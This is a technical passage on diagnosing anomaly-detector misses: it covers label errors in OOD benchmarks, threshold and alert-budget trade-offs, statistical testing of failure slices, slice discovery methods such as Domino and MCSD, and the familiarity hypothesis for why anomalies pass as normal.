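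When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from the Species dataset, the measured miss rate fell by 33.2 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance and 25.6 points for maximum softmax probability. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained an ImageNet-1K object. Because 57% of the dataset was mislabelled, even a detector that caught every real anomaly and accepted 95% of normal images would seem to miss about 54% of the dataset.

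Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set called NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. Detectors ranked differently on it than on the older sets. For one image classifier, the best method changed from ViM, which combines a classifier's features and outputs, to Mahalanobis distance, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. Cleaner labels may not fully explain these changes, because NINCO also contains different kinds of object.

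Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found an even larger change with their own hand-checked set of 31,807 images. ASH-B had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors they compared on OpenImage-O, 5.5 points above the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD it ranked sixth, 0.3 points below the maximum softmax probability. Wrong labels can explain little of this, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that only 4.9% of OpenImage-O was in-distribution. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that sets like OpenImage-O differ from ImageNet-1K in how their images were collected, and that detectors can score well by using this difference without recognizing new kinds of object. They took their own anomalies from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from.

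Checking labels takes a reasonable amount of time. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from those in ImageNet-1K and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. Later work, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), tests on both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

Reviewers should not discard an anomaly just because it is hard to recognize. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO. Classifiers often confuse these seals with sea lions, an ImageNet-1K class. But a classifier trained on more classes identified 92% of the same pictures as fur seals, so the labels are right and the images contain the information needed to tell the two animals apart. The misses should therefore count as detector errors.

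Correcting only the labels of misses also biases the results, because every correction removes a miss and measured recall can only go up. Some of the anomalies the detector caught may also be mislabeled, so reviewers should check a sample of those before anyone recalculates recall.

### Anomalies outside the detector's task

A detector that works alongside a classifier can look either for inputs that don't belong to the normal data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The two tasks overlap, since a classifier trained on cats and dogs can't be right about an airplane. But the classifier can also mistake an ordinary dog for a cat, and an OOD detector is still correct to accept that dog as normal.

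Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much OOD detection differs from detecting a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to reject every anomaly and accept every normal input, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In 18 experiments where the anomalies belonged to classes the classifier had never seen, median recall of the classifier's errors was below 93%. So in at least half the experiments, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on normal inputs.

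The 7% depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 8% of normal images, and a test contains 10,000 normal images and 10,000 from new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or 93%. With only 100 images from new classes, it catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11%. When anomalies are rare, most of a classifier's errors are likely to be on normal inputs, which OOD detection does little to prevent.

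The two tasks also diverge when familiar objects look different. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening CIFAR-10 images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one. The operator's goal for the detector determines whether those flags count as successes or false alarms.

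Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers who want to catch a classifier's failures should test detectors on those failures, not on a separate "outlier" label. In their own tests of this kind, across a wide range of conditions, no method from the literature beat the maximum softmax probability overall. Methods designed for OOD detection did best on images very unlike the training data, but lost their advantage when familiar classes just looked different.

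Yang and colleagues show that the choice of task can reverse a comparison between two detectors. They compared the maximum softmax probability with Max-Logit, which uses the classifier's largest output before the softmax step. On the same images, Max-Logit was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting the classifier's errors. The two methods ranked the anomalies almost identically. Max-Logit was better at detecting new classes because it scored misclassified normal images as more normal, which is correct for that task but wrong for detecting errors.

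Not every detector should be judged by whether it catches a classifier's errors. Yang and colleagues point out that finding new classes is useful in its own right, for example in systems that keep learning, and Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for anomaly detection with no underlying classifier. That exception covers the illustrative detector, which screens events directly. It should catch every real anomaly in its pile, so this check removes none of the 200 records. The check could remove many records for a detector that guards a classifier.

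### Near-threshold misses and deep misses

After the first two checks, 176 real misses remain. The next step is to find out how many false alarms it would take to catch each one. For a miss with score s, let r(s) be the share of normal inputs that score s or higher. This is the false positive rate the detector would have if its threshold were just low enough to flag that miss. If b is the highest false positive rate that the operator can afford, then

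- the miss is near-threshold if r(s) ≤ b, and
- the miss is deep if r(s) > b.

An engineer can estimate r(s) from ordinary, unlabelled traffic because almost all of it is normal. The few anomalies make the estimate slightly too high.

Suppose the illustrative operator can review 15,000 flags a day instead of 10,000. Lowering the threshold to use this capacity would catch 46 of the 176 recorded misses. But the recorded misses came from several months of complaints and audits, so they don't show how many more anomalies the detector would catch each day. Reviewers can estimate that by labeling a random sample of the 5,000 extra events it would flag daily. If 2% of the 5,000 are anomalies, the detector will catch 100 more a day and raise 4,900 more false alarms.

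| Illustrative threshold | Flags per day | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms per additional anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 | 0.92% | 80% | – |
| Lower | 15,000 | 900 | 14,100 | 1.41% | 90% | 49 |
| Much lower | 59,500 | 920 | 58,580 | 5.86% | 92% | 2,224 |

At the current threshold, the operator deals with 11.5 false alarms for every anomaly caught. Catching the next 100 anomalies would add 49 false alarms for each one, which may still be worthwhile if a miss does a lot of harm. In the last row, the detector also flags the rest of the top-scoring 5% of events from the earlier audit example, which catches only 20 more anomalies and adds more than 2,200 false alarms for each. The remaining 80 anomalies score below that top 5%.

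The boundary between near-threshold and deep misses therefore depends on the budget. An operator who hires more reviewers can turn some deep misses into near-threshold ones without changing the detector. In the earlier test of ODIN on house numbers, two thirds of the original misses were near-threshold for an operator who can handle flags on 20% of normal images, but most were probably deep for one who can handle only 6%.

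The new threshold should depend on the alert budget, not on the missed anomalies. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches one embarrassing miss may add thousands of false alarms a day.

### Checking the score before retraining

No threshold with an acceptable number of false alarms catches the 130 deep misses, so the detector itself has to change. The training data may be missing something, the network may never have learned the features that set these anomalies apart, or there may be a simple fault in how the detector calculates its score.

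Jaeger and colleagues found a rounding problem in the maximum softmax probability. When a classifier is very confident, the usual 32-bit precision may round its top probability to exactly 1. Many inputs then get the same score, so the detector can't rank them. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits without retraining raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

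Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a camera might produce if it failed or something covered the lens. With a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance classified every image as normal, while the maximum softmax probability from the same network flagged them all. Engineers can therefore try a different score on the deep misses before retraining the network. If the new score catches them at the same false positive rate, the network already computes something that distinguishes them from normal inputs.

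### Sorting false alarms

False alarms can go through the same checks. A reviewer may have dismissed a real anomaly, in which case the label is wrong. Or the input may be unusual in a way that the operator wanted the detector to flag. Raising the threshold removes the false alarms that score just above it, but it can also remove real anomalies. If the example operator had 4,000 fewer false alarms a day but missed 100 more anomalies, recall would fall from 80% to 70%.

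The false alarms that remain are normal inputs with high scores, and many of them are rare but legitimate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied ImageNet-1K images that show several things and so have more than one correct label. Classifiers are less certain about these images, and detectors that rely on a classifier's certainty could barely separate them from real anomalies, with an AUROC of only about 60%. Cropping can also make a normal image look more anomalous to a detector. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that three detectors had scored as more normal than 99% of the anomalies in ImageNet-OOD. The classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but two of the detectors now scored the photograph as more normal than only about 61% of the anomalies. Raising the threshold suppresses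 false alarms like these, but it also causes the detector to miss more real anomalies. Adding more examples of such inputs to the normal training data addresses them more directly, though it can also make the detector more likely to miss anomalies that resemble them.

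## Grouping misses into patterns and testing whether the patterns are real

After sorting its misses, the illustrative operator has 130 deep misses that no practical threshold would catch. Fixing them one at a time would be slow, and may be unnecessary if many share an attribute, such as a type of fraud, a camera or a time of day. Researchers call a group of inputs with a describable attribute in common a slice. To find out whether the detector does unusually badly on a slice, an engineer also needs anomalies that it caught. Suppose the operator has 520 of these from the same months, for a total of 650 anomalies and a miss rate of 20%.

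### Reading and coding misses by hand

The simplest way to look for patterns is to read the misses. A reviewer writes a short note on each one, groups similar notes into a list of codes, then rereads the misses and applies the codes consistently. This needs no software, and the reviewer may notice an attribute that nobody thought to record.

The reviewer should also code the anomalies that the detector caught, preferably without knowing which ones it caught. Foreign currency doesn't explain the misses if it is involved in 60% of them and also in 60% of the caught anomalies. At two minutes each, coding all 650 anomalies would take about 22 hours.

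Hand coding large collections takes a lot of time. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a test set of errors made by object detectors, which locate things such as cars in images, and by a model that outlines objects. Three senior researchers read the errors and wrote 42 descriptions of failure patterns, which they sorted into confusion between similar things, interference from the surroundings, and inherent visual difficulty. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the descriptions.

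Reviewers don't have to start with a blank list of codes. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, propose four ways in which anomaly detection problems differ:

- Point difficulty is how closely an anomaly resembles normal data. They define it as the probability that an oracle who knew both distributions would call the anomaly normal.
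- Relative frequency is the share of all inputs that are anomalies.
- Clusteredness is how tightly the anomalies sit together, which they measure as the variance of the normal points divided by the variance of the anomalies.
- Feature relevance is how many of the measured features help to separate anomalies from normal data, and how many are noise.

Emmott and colleagues ran six detectors on 4,369 benchmark sets, varying how similar the anomalies were to normal data, how frequent they were and how tightly they clustered. Detectors did worse as each of these increased. Tight clusters are hard to detect because many detectors look for sparse regions, and clustered anomalies make their own region dense. To estimate point difficulty, or how hard a point is to tell apart from normal data, Emmott and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous points and used its probability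 that the point is normal. An engineer with labelled misses can estimate their difficulty the same way.

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, classify anomalies by where they lie in relation to a classifier's training data. They ask three questions:

- Is the anomaly far from the normal data, or is it between two normal classes, where the classifier could confuse it with either?
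- If it is far away, is it far from all the normal data, or only from the class that the classifier assigned to it?
- Does it deviate a lot in a direction where normal data varies widely, or slightly in a direction where normal data hardly varies?

The answers give five types of anomaly. Kaur and colleagues used a small experiment to show why the type matters. Their data had two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of anomalies, and they set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal points.

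| Anomaly score | Clusters it failed to detect | Share of all anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, treating all training data as one group | Between the classes; far from each class but within the overall spread | 39% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Far from all training data | 61% |
| Reconstruction error, computed for each class | Between the classes | 81% |
| Disagreement among the nearest neighbours' class labels | Far from all training data; far from each class but within the overall spread | 15% |

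A combination of all four scores caught 99.5%. This was a toy experiment designed to separate the types, and the gains on real images were smaller and less consistent. With CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, one network's combined score caught 86%, compared with 73% for Mahalanobis distance. With house numbers as normal data and ImageNet photographs as anomalies, combining scores lowered the share caught from 99.9% to 98.0%. Still, an operator whose misses are mostly of one type can use that type as a guide to which other score to try first.

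### Comparing recall across types and metadata fields

If anomalies already have type labels, an engineer can calculate recall for each type in a few minutes. The same calculation works for any metadata field, such as the country of a payment or the camera that took a picture. Suppose one such field, A, gives the following result.

| Illustrative anomalies | Missed | Caught | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
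| With attribute A | 78 | 72 | 150 | 52% |
| Without attribute A | 52 | 448 | 500 | 10.4% |
| All | 130 | 520 | 650 | 20% |

The detector misses anomalies with attribute A five times as often as other anomalies. If it missed them at the lower rate, total misses would fall from 130 to about 68, so this pattern is worth understanding.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give a formal definition of an error slice. The model's average loss on the slice must exceed its average loss on all the data by some margin ε:

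E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε.

Here f is the model, ℓ measures how wrong it is on input X with true label Y, and S is 1 for members of the slice. The slice should also be as coherent as possible so people can interpret it. For an anomaly detector, ℓ can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, which makes the left side the slice's miss rate. Attribute A exceeds the average by 32 percentage points.

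*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) compares a slice with the rest of the data instead of the average. Measured this way, the gap for attribute A is 41.6 points. This differs from the gap to the average because the average includes the slice, and the difference grows with the size of the slice. The margin is a matter of judgement, and *Domino* requires a drop of 10 points in accuracy.

Metadata covers only what somebody chose to record. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan et al., 2025) points out that image labels such as "rainy" or "dark" take a lot of work to produce and still miss more complex situations, such as a car partly hidden by a tree. But checking existing metadata takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do that before trying more complicated methods.

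### Testing whether chance explains a slice

Suppose attribute A had no connection with misses. The 150 anomalies that have it would then be like a random draw from the 650, and would contain 30 misses on average. The variance of that number is

n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1),

where N is the 650 anomalies, K the 130 misses and n the 150 anomalies in the slice. This gives a standard deviation of 4.3. The actual count of 78 is 11 standard deviations above 30, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference between the two miss rates has a 95% confidence interval of about 33 to 50 points.

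Miss rates for small slices are much less certain. Suppose the detector missed 6 of the 15 anomalies from one supplier, a miss rate of 40%, which is twice the average. If this supplier's true miss rate were the average 20%, the probability of six or more misses would still be about 6%. The data is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 16% to 68%.

The problem gets worse when an engineer tests many attributes. A common rule is to accept a pattern if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 0.05. With 40 attributes that have no effect, this rule produces two false patterns on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false pattern is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If each attribute defined a slice of 15 anomalies, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 40 slices looked as bad as the supplier's.

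The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. For 40 attributes, each p-value has to be below 0.00125. Attribute A passes easily. A slice of 15 anomalies would need nine misses to pass, because the probability of eight or more by chance is about 0.004. The correction is strict, so engineers who can tolerate some false leads may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false patterns among those they accept. Either way, the engineer has to count every attribute tested, including those where no pattern appeared.

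Neither correction works if the engineer chose the slice by looking at which inputs the detector missed. Someone who notices a few similar misses and defines a slice around them has in effect considered more possible slices than anyone can count. Software that searches for slices has the same problem. The solution is to write down the slice's definition, then measure the miss rate on anomalies that weren't used to choose it. These can be new anomalies or a random half of the old ones, set aside before the engineer starts.

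Confirming a large effect doesn't take much data. With 20 fresh anomalies that have attribute A, eight or more misses would be good evidence, since a 20% miss rate would produce that many only 3% of the time. If the true rate is 52%, the test succeeds about 90% of the time. The supplier's slice would need about 50 fresh anomalies for the same chance of success, even if its true miss rate is 40%. Only 15 of the 650 anomalies came from that supplier, so finding 50 more would mean collecting about 2,200 new anomalies.

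Fresh data is still biased if the misses come from complaints. If customers are three times as likely to report a miss when it has attribute A, the 78 misses with A are equivalent to only 26 reported at the ordinary rate. The miss rate for A would then be about 27%, not 52%. Fresh anomalies from a random audit, or from a labelled test set assembled without the detector, avoid this bias.

### Finding slices automatically

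When nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, an engineer can group anomalies by their features. The full list of features for one input is called an embedding, and clustering software groups inputs whose embeddings are close together. But ordinary clustering ignores the detector's errors, so a cluster may contain similar anomalies that the detector mostly catches. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each input's loss to its embedding as one more number often fails to fix this, probably because the hundreds of other numbers outweigh the loss.

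Their own method, Domino, belongs to a family called slice discovery methods, which search for groups of inputs that are both similar and full of errors. It works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** Domino computes embeddings with a model such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions and places both in the same space. A picture of a dog on snow therefore lies close to the words "a dog on snow".
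2. **Slice.** Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own centre and spread, its own mix of true labels, and its own mix of predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in each slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, so that the description isn't just the name of the class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding matches the result best from a list of thousands.

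The second step maximizes

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction, and Sⱼ membership of cluster j. The algorithm alternates between calculating how probably each input belongs to each cluster and re-estimating the clusters from those probabilities. The setting γ controls how much errors matter. At zero, Domino groups inputs by content alone, and as γ rises, it increasingly groups inputs on which the model made the same kind of mistake.

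Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels, measured by adding up the absolute differences across classes. If an engineer runs it on anomalies only, every true label is "anomaly", and this sum is twice the cluster's miss rate. A cluster of the anomalies with attribute A would score 1.04, compared with 0.40 for the data as a whole.

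Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it also ranked the correct name or a synonym first about 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the kind of slice. Domino failed to find nearly two thirds of the slices, so a detector's misses may have a pattern even when Domino finds none.

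The choice of embedding matters a lot. On photographs, CLIP embeddings gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the features of the classifier under test. This is a reason not to group a detector's misses by its own features alone, since those features may not represent what the misses have in common.

### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is of little use until somebody describes it correctly, and early evaluations rarely checked whether people could. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a controlled study with 15 computer science students. The study's model recognized everyday objects in photographs, and its errors were objects it failed to detect, the same kind of error as an anomaly detector's misses.

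Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down, for each group, what kind of image the model had trouble with. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random errors. The researchers then gathered up to 40 new images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual.

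| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. People who looked only at random, unsorted errors were wrong roughly two thirds of the time, which is a reason to be cautious about hand coding.

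Coherence did not predict correctness. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select photographs the model got wrong. For example, a slice might contain 20 photographs of trains in snow that the model missed, even though it detected hundreds of other trains in snow. The description "trains in snow" would fit every photograph in the slice, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model generally misses trains in snow.

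People also described the same slice differently. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions were different.

The study was small, and the students had no special knowledge of the images. Johnson and colleagues also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions when measuring correctness, because they couldn't find enough matching images. Even so, it is hard to dispute that a description needs testing against all the inputs that fit it, including those the model got right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that software should actively show users examples that contradict their hypothesis.

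### Newer methods

Some newer methods concentrate on making slices more coherent. Yu and colleagues link each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and define a slice's manifold compactness as the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first term favours errors, the second favours compact groups, and λ sets the balance. The weights can add up to no more than a fixed share of the dataset, so the algorithm can't simply choose everything.

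Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with earlier methods on 886 benchmark settings. The table shows precision at 10. Each method ranks inputs by how confidently it places them in a slice, and precision at 10 is the share of the top ten that belong to the known weak slice.

| Why the model does badly on the slice | PlaneSpot | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relied on a misleading correlation | 26.1% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
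| The slice was rare in training | 18.1% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| The slice had wrong training labels | 29.4% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Rankings of blind spot discovery methods depend on the benchmark. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models with known blind spots on synthetic images and found PlaneSpot competitive with existing methods and often better. They also found that the methods' performance depends on how many blind spots a model has and which features define them.

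MCSD also works on text. On a set of online comments, a classifier recognized 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD found. ChatGPT compared ten comments from the slice with ten random toxic comments and described the slice as critical of conservatism and supportive of marginalized groups. Yu and colleagues read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities. Given the findings of Johnson and colleagues, though, a description based on ten comments is only a hypothesis. Testing it would mean collecting other toxic comments that fit the description and measuring how many the classifier misses.

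VISLIX makes that kind of test easier. Designed for object detectors, it clusters missed objects and false detections using embeddings of both the object and its surroundings. It leaves out errors that don't belong to any dense group, then adds nearby correct detections to each cluster to estimate the detector's recall on that slice. A language model queries a second model that takes the image as input, then writes an explanation. Users can also describe a slice in words, and VISLIX finds matching examples and calculates how well the detector does on them. This addresses the complaint that slice discovery methods run once and leave people to guess, although users still have to do the check themselves.

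GH-ESD, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on their hand-coded errors, reverses the order. A language model first proposes hypotheses, such as "bicycle at night", and a second model scores how well each detection fits them. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves. Its precision at 10 on object detection was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. The statistical check is a good idea but a fairly weak safeguard, because by default it uses the steepest slope among many groups of detections. Each group may contain as few as five detections, so some hypotheses can pass by chance.

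People can also help during the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few labelled members of a slice and repeatedly ask an annotator whether another example belongs, choosing the examples the software is least certain about. They tested this on toxic comments, using the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to predict membership with 85.8% accuracy. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easy to learn with a few hundred labels, while slices based on readers' reactions were harder. Because people had already defined these slices, the experiment shows that the method can find members of a known pattern with few labels, but it doesn't test whether the method can discover a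 new pattern. Accuracy can also overstate how well the method works when a slice is uncommon.

Medical images often come with written reports and metadata, which can help to identify a slice. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use both alongside the images. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with deliberate weaknesses, including one that had seen very few side views of patients with enlarged hearts. Precision at 10 for that slice was 0.62 with images alone, 0.74 with images, reports and metadata, and 0.91 with metadata alone. Metadata alone did best because it recorded the angle of the X-ray, which was the attribute that mattered, and adding images and reports diluted that information.

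Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that most methods describe slices with a separate language model, which has no access to how the model under test made its decisions. CB-SLICE works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It clusters errors by the concepts involved, then changes one concept at a time to find which ones determine whether an error belongs to a cluster. It also ranks slices by how informative they are and gives less weight to very small ones. The explanations are more directly tied to the model's errors, but few anomaly detectors have a concept bottleneck, so most operators would have to build a new detector to use CB-SLICE.

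### When there are only dozens of misses

Most slice discovery methods were built for classifiers, where errors are plentiful. Domino's 25 clusters would each contain, on average, about five of the illustrative operator's 130 misses. Domino may have to estimate 256 numbers per cluster just to describe the centre and spread. Running it on all traffic instead of only anomalies would make things worse, because nearly all the data would be normal and most clusters would describe normal inputs.

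The chest X-ray experiments used test sets of 300 images, 60 of which belonged to the weak slice. When Liu and colleagues created that weakness with wrong training labels, Domino's original image-only approach did no better than a baseline without clustering. With metadata alone, more than half the runs produced no valid slice. Increasing the weak slice from 20% to 30% of the test set improved results for every kind of embedding.

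MCSD always returns a slice of about the size the engineer asked for, and Domino returns its worst clusters whether or not they are unusual. Given a few dozen misses with no pattern, both would still return slices for people to describe. This failure is harder to notice than returning no slice.

Testing a short list of attributes chosen in advance is better when there are few misses. Suppose the illustrative operator had only a tenth as much data, with 13 misses and 52 catches. If the detector missed 8 of 15 anomalies with attribute A and 5 of 50 without it, the p-value would be about 0.0009, just below the limit of 0.00125 for 40 attributes. If it missed 7 of 15 and 6 of 50 instead, the p-value would be 0.007, which is above the limit. But if the engineer had picked five attributes before looking at the misses, the limit would be 0.01, and the same result would fall below it.

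## What consistent misses reveal about training data and learned features

The illustrative detector misses 52% of anomalies with attribute A but only about 10% of the rest. Even if fresh anomalies confirm this gap, the operator can't tell from it alone what to change, because it could have several causes. The network may never have learned features that separate these anomalies from normal inputs. It may have learned them, but the formula for the anomaly score may give them too little weight. In a density model, the anomalies may score as normal because they are simple. Or the detector may rely on an incidental cue that these anomalies lack, such as fine noise in an image.

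Before testing for any of these causes, an engineer should check whether the training data contains the anomalies. Operators often train on traffic they assume is normal, and the illustrative detector leaves 200 anomalies a day in its unflagged traffic. If one kind of fraud appears often enough in that traffic, the next version of the detector trained on it will learn to treat that fraud as normal. To check, the engineer can find the training examples whose features are closest to those of each miss and ask a reviewer to read them.

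### Anomalies made of familiar features

Many image anomaly detectors take their score from a classifier that learned its features to tell its own classes apart. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that these detectors work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present. An anomaly with plenty of familiar features will therefore pass as normal.

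Their explanation starts from the logit, the number that a classifier computes for each class before the softmax step. For class k, it multiplies each feature zⱼ by a learned weight wₖⱼ and adds up the results:

ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ zⱼ.

Max-Logit flags an input as anomalous if its largest logit is low. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and trucks. A violin has few of the features the classifier learned for either class, so both logits are low and the detector flags it. A fox has fur, whiskers and pointed ears. If these activate the cat features, the cat logit is high and the fox passes as normal. The fox's bushy tail doesn't affect the logits unless the network has a feature for bushy tails, and it didn't have to learn one to tell cats from trucks.

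Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then counted how many features had an activation above 1 for each image. Images from the six known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images from the other four classes averaged about 6.

They then traced individual features to the anomaly score. Their classifier was trained to recognize eight kinds of object, such as birds and trains, and they tested it on seven others, such as cats and buses. In images of the known objects, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its activation, since it responds to something present in the object, and an absence feature if blurring raised its activation. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for a given class, which makes four groups. The table shows how much each group lowered the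 largest logit for the most anomalous-looking of the unfamiliar objects, compared with the average known object of the predicted class.

| Group of features | Reduction in the largest logit |
|---|---|
| Presence features with positive weights | 6.23 |
| Absence features with negative weights | 1.11 |
| Presence features with negative weights | 0.13 |
| Absence features with positive weights | 0.05 |

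Presence features with positive weights, which are the familiar features of the predicted class, produced 83% of the reduction from these four groups. They accounted for nearly all the variation in the anomaly score across all 857 images of unfamiliar objects. Their effect reversed for the objects with the lowest anomaly scores, because those objects activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known object did. If the hypothesis is right, many deep misses should show the same pattern.

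Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them.

| Prediction | Test | Result (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class | Five combinations of known and new classes | 73–88% for Max-Logit, 45–63% for Mahalanobis distance |
| Hiding a known object should cause false alarms | Known objects blurred, new objects left sharp | Fell from 67.1% to 54.0% |
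| Training on extra classes should improve detection | 10 known classes alone, or with 80 others | Rose from 75.7% to 88.6% |

All three predictions came true, but this is weaker evidence than the blurring analysis. Training on 90 classes instead of 10 gives a network far more data, so many theories would predict an improvement. The poor results for Mahalanobis distance depend on the network and the test, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found it was the best method for one classifier on NINCO. The blurring analysis is more direct because it traces how specific features affect the score. However, blurring leaves the object's outline intact, so the analysis can miss features that respond only to shape.

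The hypothesis also predicts misses when an image contains a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one, because the familiar object produces a high logit regardless of what else is in the image. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. An engineer can check for this problem by cropping missed images to the unfamiliar object and scoring the crops. Cropping can also raise the score of a normal image, so the fair comparison is with crops of familiar objects.

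### Testing whether the features contain the difference

An anomaly can also pass when its features do differ from those of normal inputs, if the score ignores the difference. Li and colleagues distinguish these two cases with an oracle, a classifier that trains on examples of the anomalies, which a real detector normally lacks. An engineer can apply the idea to a slice in four steps:

1. Compute the network's features for some normal inputs and for anomalies from the slice, including those that the detector caught.
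2. Train a linear classifier on part of this data to tell the anomalies from the normal inputs.
3. Measure the classifier's AUROC on the rest.
4. Measure the detector's own AUROC on the same inputs.

Li and colleagues use the oracle to approximate the best that any method could do with those features. The gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% is then the AUROC lost because of the features, and the gap between the oracle's AUROC and the detector's is the AUROC lost because of the score.

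The illustrative detector catches 48% of anomalies with attribute A at a threshold that few normal inputs exceed. If the other 52% score like ordinary normal inputs, its AUROC on these anomalies is about 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5, or 74%, which is 26 points short of perfect. With an oracle AUROC of 95%, the features would account for 5 of those points and the score for 21, so the operator should try a different score. With an oracle AUROC of 76%, the features would account for 24 points, and no new score on the same features would help much.

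Li and colleagues ran the oracle on four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. It could not cleanly separate the harder anomalies, such as those in ImageNet-OOD, even though it had trained on examples of them. Performance improved only slowly with network size. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, still lost more than 5 points because of its features.

Li and colleagues also give a small example of how features can fail. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. But when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, which were not in the training data, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The plot shows only two dimensions, though, and the dogs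 may differ from the cats in others. An oracle trained on this network's features would show whether they do.

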